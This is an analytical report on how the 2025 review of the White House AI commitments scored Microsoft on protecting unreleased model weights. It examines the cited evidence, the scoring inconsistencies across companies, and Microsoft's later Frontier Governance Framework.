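# Microsoft's score on model-weight security in the 2025 review of the White House AI commitments

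## What did Microsoft promise about model weights, and how did the review test it?

In July 2023, Microsoft and six other companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House about how they would develop artificial intelligence. In the third, they promised to protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, from hackers and their own insiders. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on how well their public documents showed that they had kept the commitments. Microsoft got two points out of three on model weights, or 67%. The score is based on what Microsoft had published by the end of 2024. The researchers did not inspect Microsoft's systems, so the score doesn't measure how hard its weights would be to steal.

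### Model weights and why theft matters

Training an AI model means adjusting a very large set of numbers until the model does its task well. The weights are the final values of those numbers. They are stored as files, and anyone who copies the files can run the model.

Most of what a model costs goes into producing its weights. The research organization RAND (2024) cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids this expense and, by RAND's account, needs only the computing power to run the model and the model's architecture, the structure its designers fixed before training. RAND put the computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and a thief might work out the architecture from the weights.

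A developer also loses control of a stolen copy. It can refuse requests and ban users while the model runs on its own servers, but not once the model runs on somebody else's machine, and it cannot take the copy back. RAND counts at least one and arguably two irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. RAND argues that if future models carry risks to national security, companies will have to plan for theft by foreign states as well as by criminals and competitors.

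Weights are still easier to guard than much of what an AI company knows. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, contrast them with research know-how, which spreads through code, documents, conversations and people's memories. A company can keep weights on a few secured servers. The files for a frontier model run to terabytes, so an unauthorized transfer is easier to notice or block. Most uses of a model do not require anyone to read the full weights, so it is practical to deny nearly all staff access to them. Once a developer publishes the weights, however, there is no point in securing any particular copy.

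### The commitment

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) devotes one short paragraph to the weight-security commitment. Companies agree to treat unreleased weights as "core intellectual property", and three duties follow:

- They limit access to the weights to "those whose job function requires it".
- They establish "a robust insider threat detection program", meaning organized monitoring for misuse of access by their own staff or contractors. It should match the protection they give their most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets.
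- They keep the weights, and do any work on them, in "an appropriately secure environment", so that the weights are less likely to get out without permission.

The paragraph doesn't define "robust" or "appropriately secure", set a deadline or require any public disclosure. The sixth commitment covers public reporting on what models can do, where they fail and how companies tested them, but not on security against theft.

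The July 2023 commitment also applies only to generative models "more powerful than the current industry frontier". It lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, read this as limiting the promises to the next generation of models, which would exclude the weights of any model already on the market.

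When eight more companies signed in September 2023, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* kept the paragraph on weights word for word but applied it to models more powerful than the signatory's own most advanced one. The difference matters for Microsoft, which was then selling access to OpenAI's models and wrote of highly capable models that it "may train itself in the future". A model built by Microsoft had to surpass GPT-4 before the July promise covered its weights, but under the September wording it had to surpass only Microsoft's previous best. Microsoft signed in July, but the review draws on both versions.

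Both texts also say the companies intend the promises to last until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" come into force. Some newer laws touch on weight security, so that condition may already have been met. The Biden administration's executive order on AI was revoked after the change of president, but as Wang and colleagues point out, nobody undid the companies' promises.

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine found no mechanism in the announcement for enforcing the commitments, but it did see one indirect route through the Federal Trade Commission. The FTC can act against unfair and deceptive practices, and it has in the past treated a company's failure to keep certain public promises as such a practice.

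In *Our commitments to advance safe, secure, and trustworthy AI* (2023), Microsoft endorsed all eight commitments and added several of its own. Its detailed list is more concrete about weights than the White House text. Microsoft promised to encrypt weights in storage and in transit "where applicable", to apply stricter controls to highly capable models, and to monitor for unauthorized access or data theft by insiders and outsiders. It compared the weights of highly capable models to "crown jewels" and warned that moving them across borders was "currently trivial". It also promised to include cybersecurity measures in its annual AI transparency report "as appropriate", which committed it to some disclosure but let it decide how much. The review's scores are based only on the White House wording, so these extra pledges did not affect them.

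### How the review worked

Of the paper's four authors, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani were at Stanford, Jennifer Wang was at Brown University, and Kayla Huang was at Harvard. They published an abridged version in the proceedings of the 2025 AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society. The full version includes the written scoring rules and a justification for every mark.

The White House text includes no test for deciding whether a company has done what it promised. To create one, Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each a yes-or-no question based on an excerpt from the text. Each of the 16 companies scores 1 or 0 on each indicator, for a total of 480 scores. The weight-security commitment has three indicators, so a company can score only 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% on it. Wang and colleagues modeled this method on the Foundation Model Transparency Index,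 an earlier project, also involving Bommasani and Klyman, that grades AI developers on how much they disclose.

The researchers counted only information that a company had deliberately and directly released, which excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They considered this rule fair because it lets each company control its own score by deciding what to publish. But a company can earn a point by describing its own practices without any outside check, and it keeps the point even if a newspaper reports a security failure.

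The researchers first searched manually, collecting each company's blog posts, transparency reports, technical papers, model documentation, bug bounty pages and safety policies. They supplemented this with a script that asked Perplexity, an AI search service, about each pairing of company and indicator. It asked what the company had done since the start of 2023 that might fit the indicator, and requested links. The researchers then checked the linked documents for relevance. They acknowledge that the resulting collection of hundreds of documents is incomplete, because companies take pages down or place them several layers deep in their websites.

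Two of the four researchers then scored all 480 pairs independently, giving a source and a quotation for every mark. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and all four discussed the other 117 to settle the final scores. Wang and colleagues call the initial agreement rate "substantial agreement", which is somewhat generous. With only two possible marks, chance alone would produce agreement on about half the pairs if each scorer awarded points about as often as the final results did, in 53% of cases. On that assumption, Cohen's kappa, a standard measure on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, is roughly 0.51. Statisticians commonly label that level "moderate". Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on vague wording in the commitments. They sharpened their scoring rules as disputes came up, so the rules were not all in place when scoring began.

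A score of 1 means that the researchers found company documents sufficient to show that the company had met that part of the commitment. A score of 0 means that they found nothing relevant or too little evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Meta, for example, had stated an intention to implement insider threat detection but got a 0 because it offered no evidence of having done so, though it may well have had such a program.

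Wang and colleagues acknowledge that, apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish evidence, and that a company may have good security reasons not to disclose how it guards its weights. They graded disclosure anyway because the companies had made the commitments publicly and had spoken up for transparency. They also argue that companies could probably disclose more without harming their security or their business. That seems right for a basic fact such as whether an insider threat program exists, but it is less obvious for the details of how one works.

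The review was published in 2025 but used evidence only up to 31 December 2024, about 17 months after Microsoft made the pledge. For indicators tied to a particular model, the researchers assessed one flagship model per company as of that date, which for Microsoft was Phi-4.

### The three criteria for weight security

For each indicator, the full paper states the criterion a company must meet to earn the point. The three criteria for weight security are as follows.

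| Indicator | Promise in the White House text | Criterion for the point |
|---|---|---|
| Model weight cybersecurity practices | Store and work with the weights in an appropriately secure environment | The company has security controls for its models, and those controls protect the weights specifically. General good practice in cloud security or cybersecurity does not earn the point. |
| Insider threat detection program | Establish a robust program that matches the protection of the company's most prized trade secrets and other intellectual property | The company runs insider threat detection programs that relate to its models or AI services. |
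| Limiting weight-level access to relevant personnel | Limit access to those whose job function requires it | Only authorized personnel who need the weights for their role can access them. "Access control is specific to model weight." Restrictions on access to data and code do not count, since those are different assets. |

Companies got credit only for security measures they clearly applied to their own AI systems. Nvidia sells security services, but it got no point for weight cybersecurity because it did not clearly disclose that it uses those practices when training its own models. Similarly, Salesforce got no point for insider threats because, although it offers insider threat detection as a service, Wang and colleagues found no clear sign that it applies the service to its own AI systems.

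The criteria are much looser than the promise about the quality of security measures. The White House text calls for an "appropriately" secure environment and a "robust" insider program on a par with the protection of trade secrets, but the criteria include none of this language. A company with modest controls could earn all three points by describing them and saying that they protect its weights. Excellent security could earn none if the company described it only in general terms.

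The insider threat criterion is also the broadest of the three, since a program that covers a company's AI services would satisfy it without mentioning weights. The other two require protections for the weights specifically, so a document about how a cloud provider like Microsoft secures its platform or controls access to its systems doesn't count toward them unless it also shows that the protection extends to the weights.

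## What score did Microsoft get, and how does it compare?

Microsoft earned two points for weight security, one for cybersecurity practices and one for limited access, and missed the point for insider threats. Wang and colleagues gave a one-sentence reason for each mark. For both points earned, they cited a safety update that Microsoft published in October 2023.

| Indicator | Mark | Reason given |
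|---|---|---|
| Model weight cybersecurity practices | 1 | Microsoft has security controls specific to its models. |
| Insider threat detection program | 0 | Microsoft does not describe such a program for Phi, its own family of small models, or for its AI services. |
| Limiting weight-level access to relevant personnel | 1 | Microsoft has strong identity and access controls for its AI technology, and it logs access requests to spot anomalies and unauthorized access. |

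Microsoft earned 22 of 30 points (73.3%) across all eight commitments, placing fourth behind OpenAI with 25, Anthropic with 24 and Google with 23. It got full marks on outside reporting of vulnerabilities and on labeling AI-generated audio and images. Its worst result was one point of three on red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

The paper's text also lists a higher total for Microsoft, 83.3%, which would tie it with OpenAI for first place. This looks like a mistake, because Microsoft's 30 individual marks add up to 22 points, not the 25 that 83.3% would require. The individual marks also match the reported average of 74.4% for the six companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that includes Microsoft. The totals in the text would average 77.2%.

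### How the other companies did

Only five of the 16 companies earned any points for weight security by disclosing something about it.

| Company | Cybersecurity practices | Insider threat program | Limited access | Weight security | All 30 indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 | 0 | 1 | 67% | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 0 | 67% | 80.0% |
| Microsoft | 1 | 0 | 1 | 67% | 73.3% |
| Google | 0 | 0 | 1 | 33% | 76.7% |
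| Amazon | 1 | 0 | 0 | 33% | 66.7% |
| The other 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 13.3% to 66.7% |

All five signed the commitments in July 2023 and belong to the Frontier Model Forum. The forum's sixth member, Meta, scored zero on weight security, as did all nine companies that signed after July 2023.

Microsoft and OpenAI received the same three marks, but for different reasons. Wang and colleagues credited OpenAI with secure research environments that protect model weights, and with AccessManager, a service that controls access to sensitive resources, including weights. Their reasons for Microsoft's two points refer to its models and its "AI technology" but not to weights. In their summary of the results, they credit both companies with creating a secure research environment, but they cited one only when scoring OpenAI.

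Only Anthropic got the insider threat point, because it indicated that its security standard includes an insider risk program. OpenAI missed it even though the researchers had found an article about the company hiring someone to investigate its own employees. That fits their rule of counting only what a company itself discloses. Anthropic missed the point for limiting access to weights, so no company earned all three points through its disclosures.

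### Why there are two averages

In the abstract published with their October 2025 conference paper, Wang and colleagues reported an average weight-security score of 17%, with 11 of the 16 companies scoring zero. One version of the results section gives 22.9% instead. The difference comes from Palantir, a data analytics company that, as far as the researchers know, does not develop frontier models.

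The researchers scored Palantir inconsistently. The table explaining its marks gives it all three weight-security points by default, on the grounds that it is not a frontier developer, but the charts comparing all 16 companies give it none. Three indicators for 16 companies make 48 possible points. The five companies in the table above earned eight of these, or 16.7%. Adding Palantir's three default points raises the total to 11, or 22.9%.

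The lower figure is the better guide to what companies disclosed, since Palantir's points do not reflect any disclosure. Counting those points would also make Palantir the only company with a perfect score and reduce the number of companies at zero to ten. The researchers applied the default unevenly. Scale AI's flagship, like Palantir's, was a product rather than a model, but Scale AI got three zeros because the researchers found no relevant evidence.

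There is still a case for treating companies like Palantir differently, because a company with no frontier weights hasn't failed to protect them. Wang and colleagues write that the weight-security commitment made little sense for companies that largely do not develop models. On watermarking, they gave full marks to companies whose models don't produce audio or images. For weight security, it would be cleaner to leave Palantir out of the average, which gives 8 of 45, or 17.8%. Microsoft's score is 67% under any of these methods, well above the average.

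The average across all 30 indicators also varies between versions, from 52% in the abstract on the journal's website to 53% in a preprint and 54% in the conference paper. The marks in the comparison charts add up to 251 of 480, or 52.3%. Adding Palantir's three default points makes it 52.9%, which may explain the 53% but doesn't explain the 54%.

### What choosing Phi-4 does to the score

The researchers scored Microsoft's model-specific indicators on its flagship, Phi-4. They defined a flagship as the model they judged to be a company's most prominent or most capable, guided by how the company described it.

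Microsoft announced Phi-4, a small language model with 14 billion parameters, or weights, in December 2024. In January 2025 it put the weights on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, where anyone could download them. The weights therefore needed protection for only a short time after the review's cutoff date, and by the time the review came out there was no reason to steal them. The other four companies that earned points all kept their flagship models' weights private: OpenAI's o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.0 and Amazon's Nova.

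The July 2023 commitment also probably never covered Phi-4, since the model would have had to surpass GPT-4. Microsoft reported that Phi-4 beat GPT-4 at answering science and math questions but acknowledged that its range of skills was limited, so it is hard to call Phi-4 more powerful overall. Phi-4 could more plausibly have met the lower threshold in the September 2023 wording by surpassing the models Microsoft had announced before it. Even then, the commitment would have covered Phi-4 only until its release, because it applies to unreleased weights.

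Wang and colleagues focused on flagship models because the September text names several companies' leading models and because many companies build most of their AI products on their flagship. The second reason applies poorly to Microsoft, whose best-known AI product, Copilot, relied mainly on OpenAI's models. The researchers acknowledge that the commitments may also cover other models.

The assessment of Microsoft leaves out two kinds of weights. The first is the weights of any larger model that Microsoft was training but had not released, which the commitment was meant to protect. The second is the weights of the OpenAI models that Microsoft offers through Azure, its cloud service. These would be a far more valuable target than Phi-4's. The White House text refers to "proprietary and unreleased" weights but does not specify what responsibility a company has for another developer's weights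 on its servers, so it is unclear whether Microsoft's promise covers them.

The researchers did not treat these OpenAI models consistently either. When they scored Microsoft on sharing information with governments, they looked for information about Microsoft's own models and set aside the OpenAI models it offers on Azure. But they gave Microsoft a point for a tool that lets people check the origin of images made with OpenAI's DALL-E through Azure.

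Even so, choosing a different flagship model would probably not have changed Microsoft's score on weight security. Its two points are based on a document published more than a year before Phi-4, so the document can't be evidence of how Microsoft protected that model. The zero for insider threats doesn't depend on Phi-4 either, because a program covering Microsoft's AI services in general would have earned the point.

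Meta seems to have faced a stricter test than Microsoft. It got no point for cybersecurity practices because it did not specifically indicate that it protected the weights of its Llama models. Microsoft could have lost that point too if the researchers had required the same link between its controls and Phi-4. Microsoft did lose the point for reporting safety evaluations because of the choice of Phi-4 as its flagship, since the Phi-4 technical report had no results on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

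### Would disclosing more weaken security?

A company might score low on disclosure because it is being cautious. Publishing which systems guard its weights and how employees get access to them may help an attacker decide whom to target or which software to probe.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but they reply that at least one company met each of the three indicators. They say this suggests that the others could make "Pareto improvements", becoming more open without becoming less secure.

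Palantir's default points alone would satisfy all three indicators, but the reply holds without them. Four companies earned the point for cybersecurity practices, three earned the point for limiting access, and only Anthropic earned the point for insider threats, where the support is weakest. The reply would still hold if Microsoft's two points were also removed, since OpenAI earned the same two.

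But the argument is weaker than the researchers suggest. The few companies that disclosed something evidently thought the risk was acceptable, but that doesn't mean there was no risk. No company earned all three points through disclosure, so there is also no example of one covering the whole commitment in public.

The reply is most convincing for the one point Microsoft missed. An attacker would learn little if Microsoft confirmed that it has an insider threat program, because anyone planning to steal from a company that size would already expect it to monitor its staff.

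## Does the cited evidence support the three marks?

The evidence supports Microsoft's point for cybersecurity practices. The evidence for its limited-access point doesn't meet the review's criterion, because the controls Microsoft described were not specific to weights. The zero for insider threats is defensible, but the evidence for awarding that point is at least as strong as the evidence for limited access, where Microsoft received one.

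### What Microsoft wrote

Microsoft (2023) issued the safety update on 26 October 2023, three months after making its promise and 14 months before the review's cutoff. The British government was about to host an AI safety summit and had asked for information on nine areas of policy, including how companies secure model weights. Microsoft replied with the update, a 24-page document titled *Microsoft's AI Safety Policies*. Wang and colleagues cited it for six of Microsoft's 22 points: two on weight security, one on bug bounties and three on labeling AI-generated content.

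The security section is less than two pages long, and its text mentions model weights only twice. The first mention just lists them among the things that Microsoft's cybersecurity practices protect. Much of the section is about building secure products. Microsoft requires all its product teams to follow its Security Development Lifecycle, a set of practices that includes working out in advance how an attacker might break a product. For AI, Microsoft had added staff training, a scale for ranking vulnerabilities and guidance on new kinds of attack. This is good general practice, but it doesn't show who can reach the weights or how Microsoft protects them.

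Five statements bear more directly on the marks.

| Practice Microsoft described | What it applied to | Source in Microsoft's footnote |
|---|---|---|
| Strong identity and access control, and security monitoring for external and internal threats | "Our AI environments" | Its own July 2023 promises |
| Encryption in storage and in transit "where applicable", with stricter controls where the risk is higher | Model weights, with highly capable models as the example of higher risk | Its own July 2023 promises |
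| Identity and access management, and insider threat monitoring | Cloud infrastructure | A general explainer on cloud infrastructure |
| Time-limited access for staff with an approved business need | Datacenter buildings | A page on physical access to datacenters |
| Logging access requests and analyzing the data for anomalies | Not specified in the sentence | The same page on physical access |

Microsoft never specified whether the first two statements cover its own model weights, OpenAI's or both. It said OpenAI was developing its frontier models on Microsoft's Azure infrastructure and asked readers to consult the two companies' replies together.

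### Cybersecurity practices: the point holds up

To earn this point, a company needs security controls that protect the weights specifically. Encrypting the weights qualifies, because someone who copies the encrypted file or steals the disk it is on can't use the weights without the key. Encryption in transit gives the same protection while the files move between machines.

The mark also fits how Wang and colleagues scored most other companies. Amazon got the point for describing its security practices for model weights on its cloud service. Cohere didn't, because it cited only SOC 2, a general security standard, and gave no details about weights. Apple lost the point because the system it described, Private Cloud Compute, does not address weight security.

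Still, Microsoft disclosed very little. It didn't explain when encryption is "applicable" or name any of the stricter controls for highly capable models. Encrypting weights in storage and in transit also ordinarily leaves them unencrypted while the model runs, and the White House text covers "working with the weights" as well as storing them. Anthropic gave more detail for the same point, including two-party controls, which stop one person from acting alone.

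Microsoft also did not reserve encryption for its most valuable models. Elsewhere in the update, it noted that it encrypts by default the models customers adapt for their own use through its Azure OpenAI service.

The evidence that Microsoft had put the measure into practice is thin too. The footnote to Microsoft's sentence on encryption refers to the company's own July promises. In the version dated 19 July, Microsoft wrote that weights "will be encrypted", again "where applicable". By October it had put nearly the same sentence into the present tense, without citing an audit or a technical document. The change of tense matters because the researchers gave Meta no credit for a stated intention. The only step since July that Microsoft named in its security section was to connect its security requirements more closely with its rules for responsible AI.

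A stronger objection to awarding the point is that the update predates Phi-4. Wang and colleagues give weight cybersecurity as an example of an indicator they scored on the flagship model, which, applied literally, would require evidence about Phi-4. They seem to have held Google to that standard, denying it the point because it gave no information about weight security in training its Gemini models. But the written criterion refers only to a company's "models", and Microsoft earned the point under that wording.

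The update doesn't support the statement in the researchers' summary of the results that Microsoft created a secure research environment. The closest phrase in the update is "our AI environments", which could cover almost any system Microsoft uses for AI. The statement looks like a slip, and it doesn't affect the score, because encryption is enough to earn the point.

### Limited access: the controls are not specific to weights

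The criterion for this point is stricter, because the control must apply specifically to weights and limit access to staff whose role requires it. Wang and colleagues credited Microsoft with access control and logging of access requests. Microsoft described these practices in separate paragraphs, and neither description meets the criterion.

The first practice applies to "our AI environments", a term Microsoft didn't define. These environments presumably include the systems that hold weights, but they could also hold data and code, and controls on those don't count under the criterion. Microsoft also didn't explain who gets access or how it decides.

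The second practice appears to concern entry to buildings. In the update, the sentence about logging comes right after one about how Microsoft controls entry to its datacenters, and both cite the same page on physical access. On that page, Microsoft says it logs access requests and "entrance/exit events" and analyzes the data to prevent unauthorized access. The next paragraph is about surveillance of doors, cages and locked cabinets. Another Microsoft page on datacenter security repeats the update's wording about "outer and inner perimeters" and lists fencing among the protections. Out of context, the sentence about logging could easily be read as being about logging who opens sensitive files, which may be why it counted toward this point.

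Physical security helps protect weights, since a thief could otherwise carry off the hardware. But an employee with the right permissions can copy files over a network without entering a datacenter. The update's only rule limiting access to staff with a business need applies to the buildings.

Microsoft has some claim to the benefit of the doubt. It was answering a question about securing weights, and its sentence on encrypting them directly follows the one on access control. Its stricter controls for highly capable models may well include tighter limits on access. But the researchers did not make similar allowances for several other companies. The table below is based on the reasons they gave for each mark.

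| Company | Evidence on access | Specific to weights? | Limited by role or need? | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A service that manages access to sensitive resources, including weights | Yes | Not stated | 1 |
| Google | Controls that limit access to necessary personnel for business purposes | No | Yes | 1 |
| Microsoft | Access control for AI technology, and logs of access requests | No | No | 1 |
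| Cohere | Limits on access to cloud infrastructure and other sensitive tools | No | Yes | 0 |
| Anthropic | Access management tools in its security standard | No | Not stated | 0 |
| Inflection | Restrictions on access to data and code | No | Not stated | 0 |

Cohere's evidence was arguably better than Microsoft's, because Cohere said it limits access to employees who need it for their role. Cohere lost the point on the grounds that securing cloud infrastructure "is not equivalent to securing access to model weights". The same reasoning would rule out Microsoft's controls on its AI environments, and even more clearly its controls on datacenter doors. Anthropic lost the point for not tying its access tools to weights, which Microsoft didn't do either.

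Google's point looks doubtful for the same reason. The cited document covers how Google protects its production services, and the researchers' explanation doesn't mention weights. Of the three companies that earned the access point, only OpenAI earned it with evidence that the researchers explicitly connected to weights.

### Insider threats: a close call

Wang and colleagues found no insider threat program for Phi or Microsoft's AI services, and they cited no document for this mark. But Microsoft mentioned insider threats twice in the update they used for the other two marks. It said it monitors its AI environments for internal threats, and it referred to "insider threat monitoring" for its cloud infrastructure.

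The case for the zero is that Microsoft mentioned monitoring but didn't describe a program. It didn't explain what it monitors for, who does the monitoring or how they respond when they find something. In a footnote, it listed several of its security teams and their duties, such as responding to incidents around the clock and tracking sophisticated attackers, but it didn't assign insider threats to any of them. "Internal threats" is also ambiguous, since it could include an outsider who has already broken into the network. The second mention covers cloud infrastructure in general, whereas the researchers looked for evidence tied to Nova when they scored Amazon and to Gemini when they scored Google.

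However, the criterion is loose. It requires only a program that covers a company's AI services, and it sets no minimum level of detail. Monitoring AI environments for internal threats comes close to meeting it.

Anthropic didn't have to provide much detail either. The researchers relied on its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2023) first proposed in September 2023. A version took effect in October 2024. The insider risk program that earned the point is part of the ASL-2 security standard, which the policy required for Anthropic's current models. Anthropic named a program and linked it to its models, while Microsoft named an activity and linked it to its AI environments. That difference is real but too small to justify a third of the score. The researchers' explanation of Anthropic's mark names the Responsible Scaling Policy, but their reference is to a different Anthropic document,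 *Frontier Model Security*.

Microsoft's July promises strengthen its case. Besides monitoring for data theft by insiders, Microsoft promised to test periodically whether its detection worked and to "continue to investigate and respond to insider threats" under its internal policies. These promises sound much more like a program than the two brief mentions in the update. Microsoft published them well before the cutoff and cited them in the update's footnotes, but Wang and colleagues did not list them in their references. They might not have changed the mark, because most describe what Microsoft would do, but the promise to "continue" investigating insiders implies that Microsoft was already doing so.

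The zero for insider threats is harder to defend because Microsoft received the access point. Its access controls and its monitoring for internal threats appear in the same sentence of the update, and both apply to "our AI environments". The researchers credited the access controls, even though that criterion requires a link to weights, but not the monitoring, for which a link to AI services would be enough. If the sentence is too general to earn the insider point, Microsoft should not have received the access point either.

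### How much the score could change

A single different decision would change Microsoft's weight-security score by 33 percentage points but its overall score by just over three.

| Reading of the evidence | Cybersecurity practices | Insider threat program | Limited access | Weight security | All 30 indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 1 | 0 | 1 | 67% | 22 (73.3%) |
| Strict on access | 1 | 0 | 0 | 33% | 21 (70.0%) |
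| Generous on insider threats | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 23 (76.7%) |
| Strict on access, generous on insider threats | 1 | 1 | 0 | 67% | 22 (73.3%) |
| Strict on access, with evidence about Phi-4 required for cybersecurity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 20 (66.7%) |

The strict reading of access follows the written criteria most closely. It would give Microsoft one point out of three, the same as Amazon on weight security and behind OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft would still be fourth overall, one point ahead of Amazon and Meta. The average weight-security score for the 16 companies, without Palantir's default points, would fall from 16.7% to 14.6%.

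With the generous reading of insider threats, Microsoft would tie with Google for third place overall. It would also be the only company to earn full marks on weight security through disclosure, based on a few sentences. That score would be hard to justify, because it combines a lenient decision on insider threats with a point for access that the evidence doesn't support.

Moving the point from access to insider threats would keep Microsoft's total the same and give the company the same three marks as Anthropic. This is the most favorable result consistent with the access criterion, and it depends on counting a brief mention of monitoring as evidence of a program. The published 67% is therefore within the range the evidence allows, but not for the reasons the researchers gave.

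## What has Microsoft disclosed about its security since?

The most important addition since the 2023 safety update is a policy called the Frontier Governance Framework. Microsoft first published it in February 2025, less than two months after the review's cutoff, and revised it a year later. Unlike the 2023 update, it specifies which teams may have access to the weights of Microsoft's most capable models. But that rule applies only to models Microsoft rates as high risk, and the framework still doesn't describe an insider threat detection program. Under the review's criteria, Microsoft would probably still get two points of three, though with better evidence for the point on limiting access to weights.

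### The latest models and transparency report

Since releasing Phi-4, its flagship in the review, Microsoft has built a series of proprietary models called MAI. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) announced more in November. A reviewer repeating the review today would probably choose an MAI model as the flagship. Customers use MAI-Thinking-1, the general-purpose reasoning model in the series, through Microsoft's cloud, so its weights still need protection after launch, unlike Phi-4's.

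Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card* contains nothing on how the company stores the model's weights, which staff can access them or how it watches for insider threats. Its closest statement is that Microsoft secures and manages the model on Azure's "enterprise-grade infrastructure". In *Introducing MAI Thinking 1*, the company also promises "enterprise-grade security and compliance" through Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. Both statements are about the service customers buy, and neither would earn a point because the review's criterion for cybersecurity practices excludes general cloud security.

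The omission isn't surprising in a model card, which is mainly a guide for people who use the model. It is more notable in Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), because Microsoft promised in July 2023 to include cybersecurity measures in this annual report "as appropriate". The 2026 edition covers cybersecurity at length, including defenses against malicious instructions hidden in material that an AI system reads, but it has no passage on protecting weights from theft or on insider threats.

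The most relevant paragraph covers AI development. Microsoft says it has already improved how it handles access credentials and sensitive data in "AI development workflows", using identity and access controls, automated scanning and other measures. These changes should make weights harder to steal, since a thief could use a stolen password or key to reach them. But Microsoft doesn't mention weights or explain who gets access, so the paragraph has the same weakness as the 2023 reference to "our AI environments".

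Much of the report's other material on access control concerns AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence. Microsoft describes giving each agent an identity and restricting the tools it can use. That description doesn't show which employees can open a file of model weights.

Microsoft also disclosed that its Security Response Center received over 11,000 submissions about security problems in 2025, and that more than 600 became full AI safety or security cases. Information disclosure accounted for 21.3% of cases, but the breakdown has no separate category for model weights.

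### The Frontier Governance Framework

The policy has two versions, Microsoft's original *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) and its later *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026). Microsoft traces the policy to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which it and 15 other AI developers made in May 2024, rather than to its White House promise. But the subject is much the same, because the 2024 commitments also included investing in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards for unreleased weights.

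Under the framework, Microsoft first tests its most advanced models on general abilities such as reasoning, tool use and software engineering. If a model shows frontier capabilities, Microsoft assesses it more closely and rates it low, medium, high or critical on specific dangerous capabilities. The security measures depend on the rating.

| Model | Security measures | How firm the requirement is |
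|---|---|---|
| Any model that Microsoft puts through the first tests | "Robust baseline security protection", without details | Applies to every such model |
| High risk | Limits on who can access the weights, encryption of the weights, and tests that simulate an attempt to steal them | Applies once a model gets the rating |
| Critical risk | Probably tamper-resistant workstations with extra logging, and physical limits on how fast data can leave systems that hold weights | Microsoft says the practices need more work |

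Microsoft allows only core research, safety and security teams to access the weights of its most capable high-risk models. It says the overall aim is protection against "most cybercrime groups and insider threats". This resembles the third of five security levels in RAND's report on protecting model weights. Systems at that level can probably stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders. Microsoft uses RAND's levels as a benchmark for unreleased weights, but it doesn't state which level it has reached or is aiming for.

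The limits on data transfer could help even after an attacker gets in. Copying one terabyte of weights over a connection capped at one megabit per second would take about three months, which would give the company time to notice. Microsoft hasn't committed to a particular cap and describes the limits only as a likely requirement for critical-risk models.

Microsoft bases the level of security on a model's rating before it adds safety measures. This is sensible, because someone who steals the weights can often retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests.

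The conditional design leaves a gap, though, because Microsoft doesn't identify any model as high or critical risk in the framework, the 2026 transparency report or the MAI-Thinking-1 model card. The threshold for high risk is demanding. On autonomy, for example, a model qualifies if it can complete a range of tasks that would take a person several days and correct complex errors along the way, or if it can do the vast majority of coding tasks at an expert's level.

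Microsoft promises only baseline protection for models below the high-risk threshold, and it does not describe what that protection includes. The White House commitment calls for protecting every model it covers, whether or not the model is dangerous.

The timing of Microsoft's risk ratings could also be a problem. Weights exist from the start of training, but Microsoft assesses a model closely and rates its risk only after the first tests have shown frontier capabilities. It runs those tests during the initial training as well as before release, which should shorten the delay. Microsoft doesn't say how soon the closer assessment follows or whether it protects the weights as high risk in the meantime.

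The security measures barely changed between the two versions of the framework. In the 2026 transparency report, Microsoft says the revisions "do not reflect shifts in operational policy". But Microsoft changed which models it tests. The original covered any model that Microsoft was optimizing for frontier capabilities or expected to have them, and any model whose initial training used more than 10^26 computing operations. The revision covers models that fall under frontier AI laws and models that Microsoft has substantially retrained.

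This could cover some smaller models, because the European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of Microsoft's earlier threshold. But Microsoft has dropped its promise to test every model it expects to reach the frontier, whether or not the law requires it.

The revision also added loss of control and harmful manipulation to the dangerous capabilities Microsoft tracks, but Microsoft hasn't yet set rating thresholds for either. Only the three original categories (weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and autonomy) have thresholds that can trigger the stronger weight protections.

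The framework also doesn't clearly cover the OpenAI weights on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft says the framework governs how it develops its own frontier models, although it also tests other companies' models if it retrains them substantially. Just hosting a model on Azure doesn't appear to bring its weights under these rules.

### Re-reading the three marks

The marks below come from assessing Microsoft's newer documents against the criteria that Wang and colleagues applied to evidence up to December 2024. They are not a published score.

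| Indicator | Published mark | Most relevant new evidence | Re-reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weight cybersecurity practices | 1 | Encryption of weights and simulated theft attempts for high-risk models | 1 |
| Insider threat detection program | 0 | Protection against insider threats as an aim, with no detection program described | 0, provisionally |
| Limiting weight-level access to relevant personnel | 1 | Access to the most capable models' weights limited to certain teams | 1 |

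Microsoft would keep the cybersecurity point. Encryption was already enough to earn it in 2023, and the simulated thefts are a second measure aimed specifically at weights. They also go beyond listing a control, because they can help Microsoft find and fix weaknesses. Microsoft hasn't published any results, but the criterion doesn't require them.

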